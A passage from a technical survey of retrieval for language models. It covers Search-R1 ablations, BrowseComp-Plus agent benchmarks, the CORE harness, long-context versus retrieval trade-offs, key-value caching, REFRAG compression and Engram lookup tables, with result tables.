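| No search, no training | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| One search, no training | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 without the mask | 38.8 | 56.7 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 30.4 | 34.3 |
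| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 scored 12.7 points higher on average than a model that searched once, but that model had no training on the tasks. Training without any search raised the average by 9.5 points, so some of Search-R1's lead probably comes from learning to reason and to answer in the expected form. A model trained in the same way but limited to one search would separate the effect of training from that of repeated searching. Most of the lead disappeared when Search-R1 was trained without the mask that excludes retrieved text from the training loss.

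Older specialised systems still did better than Search-R1 on the datasets they had trained on. FiD was about three points ahead on Natural Questions with a reader about a ninth of the size, and the much larger Atlas was about seven points ahead on KILT's version of HotpotQA. Search-R1's advantage is that a single model also improved on five datasets it had not trained on.

In the first 100 training steps, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler. They then grew longer as it learned to search more often. With the GRPO algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same question instead of training a second network to predict rewards, the model learned faster, but training eventually became unstable.

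### Separating the agent from the retriever

Natural Questions is too easy to test this kind of search. BrowseComp is much harder, with 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers designed to be difficult to answer even with the web. But agents usually look for the answers with a live search engine, whose contents and ranking keep changing, so a difference between two systems' scores could come from the model, the search engine or the date.

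Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to remove this uncertainty. They gave o3 each question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones, after which 830 questions remained. To make the search difficult, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages Google returned. The store has 100,195 documents, with about six containing evidence and 76 distracting ones for each question.

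Every agent searches this same store, so the model and the retriever can vary independently. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of searches. In the column headings, Qwen3 refers to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding retriever.

| Model | Correct, BM25 | Searches, BM25 | Correct, Qwen3 | Searches, Qwen3 |
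|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion | 3.9 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

A better retriever helped every model, and most also needed slightly fewer searches. Results differed even more between models than between retrievers. Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, so its training on Wikipedia questions evidently didn't teach it to keep searching on hard ones.

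The models had more trouble finding evidence than using it. When Chen and colleagues put all the evidence documents for each question in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, a gap of about ten points. The gap was 25 points when the models had to find the evidence with the same dense retriever.

Rewriting the query also finds documents that one long list of results would miss. When the query was the complete question, BM25's top 100 results included 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's 23 BM25 searches included 61.7% of the evidence documents, with at most about 116 results per question. With the Qwen3 retriever, the share rose from 47.7% in a single top 100 to 79.0% over about 109 results. The model's queries make up for much of BM25's weakness, but GPT-5 still scored 14 points lower with BM25 than with the dense retriever.

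More reasoning led to more searching. At its lowest reasoning setting, the open model gpt-oss-120B made about two searches per question and answered 24.9% of the questions correctly. At its highest setting, it made about 18 searches per question and answered 42.9% correctly.

### Scores in late 2026

BrowseComp-Plus is now close to solved. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report 94.9% for GPT-5.4 in *CORE*, slightly above GPT-4.1's score with all the evidence in its prompt. They changed only the harness, the program that runs the searches and selects the text the model receives.

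The argument for CORE is that search and reading need different lengths of text. Retrievers score long passages more reliably because long passages contain more context, but everything the program returns stays in the prompt for the rest of the task, so the returned text should be short. CORE splits documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and finds the 300 best by comparing one vector for each passage with one for the query. A ColBERT-type model then compares the query with each of these passages token by token and picks ten. The same token scores show which part of each passage matches best, and the agent gets only that part, roughly a tenth of the passage. The agent can request the surrounding text, and the harness replaces any snippet it has already shown with a short reference.

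Vuong and colleagues tested these parts with Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model that has 30 billion parameters and special training for research tasks:

| Setup | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 4.6 |
| Dense retrieval only | 62.6 |
| With token-level reranking and snippets | 70.8 |
| With requests for context and removal of repeats as well | 80.1 |

The model can answer almost none of the questions from its weights alone. Vuong and colleagues attribute the second gain to snippets that are more relevant and shorter. But this step also changed which passages the agent received, so the effect of length alone is uncertain.

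The next table compares three harnesses running GPT-5.4 on larger stores. All three use the same dense index, but only CORE reranks the results. ClimbMix is a general web collection that wasn't assembled for these questions.

| Store | Documents | Questions | Tongyi harness | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 30.2 | 42.7 | 51.3 |
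| ClimbMix | 553 million | 57 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 68.4 |

With the same model, changing only the harness moves the score by 10 to 21 points, so an agent's published score is a poor measure of its model. The harder stores also leave plenty of room for improvement. A store's difficulty depends on more than its size, since GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia even though ClimbMix has about 90 times as many documents. The questions differ, and the same fact often appears in many places in ClimbMix. With CORE, GPT-5.4 found only 20% of the relevant ClimbMix documents but answered 68% of the 57 questions, a score with a standard error of about six points.

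Some agents search without a prepared index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an agent terminal tools to search the BrowseComp-Plus documents directly, so the agent needs no embedding model and the store doesn't have to be re-encoded when documents change.

Repeated search takes a lot of computation. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model hands out work to other models. With GPT-5, the system averaged 491 steps per BrowseComp question, and the coordinating model alone processed 21.75 million tokens per question. Excluding repeated readings of the same prompt, the whole system's total is 5.18 million, so most of the processing was rereading earlier text.

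Retrieved text can fill even a long context window. When the Arabic-centred Jais 3 models search the web to answer BrowseComp questions, their harness deletes all earlier searches and results once the prompt reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model continues without them (*Jais 3*, 2026).

### Could a model read everything instead?

A developer whose model accepts a million tokens could try to skip retrieval and put the documents directly in the prompt. This works when the collection is small or somebody has already selected the right documents. Six BrowseComp-Plus documents of average length come to about 32,000 words, and GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question from prompts like that. Qwen3-32B failed on 50 questions because the evidence was too long for its context window.

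The complete BrowseComp-Plus collection is tiny compared with the web, but at about 520 million words it is over 500 times too large for a million-token prompt. A model could still read such a collection one document at a time. *MExAS* (2026) tests this on tasks that require finding every relevant document in a collection. Its baseline, in which a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read and judged each document separately, found 80.8% of the relevant documents. Claude Opus 5.5, which searched instead, found 84.2% in a tenth of the collection and 81.2% in the full collection. The baseline also selected more irrelevant documents, which the paper attributes to the weaker model.

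A strong agent can find about as much by searching as a weaker model finds by reading everything, and its performance drops only slightly as the collection grows. This is weaker evidence about whether searching or reading works better in general, because the two systems used different models.

A model that reads the whole collection also has to reread it for each new question. Reading the BrowseComp-Plus collection once with a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token takes roughly as much computation as encoding it with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, but the retriever's index can be reused for all later questions. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) classes retrieval as a way of using more computation on each answer, because the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt. In that view, supplying whole documents is at the high-computation end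 of the same range, and a retriever is a way to choose which text the model processes.

Processing a long prompt also involves a kind of retrieval. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small component called an indexer scores the stored vectors of earlier tokens against the current token, and attention then uses only the 512 highest-scoring vectors, along with the 128 most recent tokens. In the upper half of the network, the first layer scores the entire context and picks up to 2,048 blocks of eight positions. Later layers that run their own search are limited to these 16,384 positions. This resembles a fast retriever followed by a reranker, except that it returns the model's own vectors instead of text. Retrieval and long context are therefore less distinct than they seem, because a model with a million-token prompt also has to select a small part of it.

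### Encoding text once and using it again

FiD's split between encoding text and writing the answer has partly returned, because search agents take in far more text than they write.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The lower 20 act as an encoder, and the upper 20 derive most of their attention keys and values from the encoder's final output:

$$C_l = H_{20}\,W_l,$$

where $H_{20}$ holds the vectors after layer 20, $W_l$ is a learned matrix for upper layer $l$, and $C_l$ holds that layer's entries before any compression. For most of the prompt, the model can therefore skip the upper layers. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to read and 16 billion to write. The upper layers depend on the lower ones much as a T5 decoder depends on its encoder, but DeepSeek credits the idea to YOCO, a 2024 design for sharing stored keys and values between layers, and not to FiD. The model also encodes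 the whole prompt together and in order, so each passage can draw on the ones before it.

The memory problem that slowed FiD's decoder is now much smaller. FiD with T5-large stores about 98,000 bytes of keys and values per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes, apart from a small store for the most recent tokens, because its layers share entries and it stores each number in about four bits. A million-token prompt takes less than 1 GB.

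DeepSeek also keeps these entries on disk for at least 72 hours, so the next step of a task doesn't have to process the earlier prompt again. This is called prefix caching, and it works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. CORE never edits results it has already returned, partly to keep the beginning of the prompt unchanged.

Prefix caching can't help when the same passage appears in a different prompt, because the passage's vectors depend on everything before it. A per-passage cache solves this by encoding each passage alone and storing the result for any later question. The stored vectors therefore contain nothing from the question or the other passages, and the model can connect them only in later layers and tokens. FiD also encodes passages separately, but it includes the question with each one. A per-passage cache also takes a lot of storage. At 890 bytes per token,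 DPR's 21 million Wikipedia passages would take about 2.4 TB, compared with 65 GB for their search vectors.

*REFRAG* (2025) reduces the number of vectors instead. It splits retrieved passages into chunks, compresses each chunk into one embedding in advance, and gives the decoder that embedding in place of the chunk's tokens. If each chunk had 16 tokens, ten 128-token passages would take up 80 input positions instead of 1,280, and self-attention among them would need 1/256 as many scores.

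Compression can lose a name or a number that the answer depends on. REFRAG therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a small policy that chooses which chunks the decoder should get in full. The decoder needs no new layers, but it needs further training to use the embeddings.

REFRAG produced its first output token 30.75 times as fast as the uncompressed model, 3.75 times the speed-up of the previous method, with no loss in perplexity. The time to the first token is mostly spent processing the prompt, so the gain for a long answer would be smaller. Perplexity is an incomplete test because one wrong digit can ruin an answer yet barely change the average over a long text. *REFRAG* also reports better results than LLaMA on practical tasks when the compressed model uses the saved space for more text.

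### Lookup tables inside the network

RETRO and kNN-LM look things up while the network is processing text. The most similar recent design, Engram, looks up fixed phrases in a table of learned vectors inside the model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that an ordinary transformer wastes several layers on recognising such phrases. To process the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example, a model first represents a country, then a title, and only by about the sixth layer a particular person.

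For each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, so at the end of this example it uses "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each phrase into a row number in a table. There are too many possible phrases to give each its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses eight hashes for each phrase length, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table are unlikely to share a row in all eight. The 16 rows together form one vector $e$.

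This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the network has to decide whether it fits. With $h$ as the token's current vector and $d$ as its length, it computes a gate between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)^{\top}\,\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

and adds $\alpha\,W_V e$ to the token's vector, after a small smoothing step over neighbouring tokens. Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. When the phrase doesn't suit the context, the gate can stay near zero.

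Cheng and colleagues added Engram to a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. To keep the comparison fair, they replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with tables containing the same number of parameters, 5.7 billion. The models with and without Engram each had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had larger tables.

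| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion | With Engram, 26.7 billion | With Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |

Engram helped more with reasoning than with obscure facts, which is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that it frees layers for other work. The vectors in the fifth layer of the Engram model were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the model without Engram. The tables also helped the model find information in a long prompt. After both models had trained on longer texts, Engram raised accuracy from 84.2% to 97.0% on a test that hides several facts in up to 32,000 tokens, even when the two models had started from the same pre-training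 loss.

With the tables switched off, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading-comprehension test. This suggests that the tables hold much of the model's factual knowledge, though part of the loss may occur because the model was never trained without them.

The tables barely affect speed, because the row numbers depend only on the input tokens and the system can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed generation by at most 2.8%. kNN-LM can't start its lookup that early, because the network must first compute its query vector.

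Large models already use the method. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in such tables and another 552 billion in the rest of the network. It looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens at two points in the network, with eight tables of about 16 million rows for each phrase length at each point. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the same combination of hashed phrases and a gate, and reports the same advantage, added capacity with almost no extra computation. *NGM* (2026) aims to get some of the benefit without training, by building phrase vectors from the token vectors of an already trained model.

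These tables do a different job from a text store. Engram finds its rows using only the last few tokens, so it can't look up an answer that depends on the meaning of a whole question. The rows are numbers learned in training, often shared between phrases, so nobody can read or cite them, or correct a single fact. Cheng and colleagues contrast such learned memories with REALM and RETRO, whose stores people can edit.

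On PopQA's obscure entities, even the larger tables raised the score by only two points, while adding three passages from one search to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 14.0 to 39.2. These results come from different models, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.
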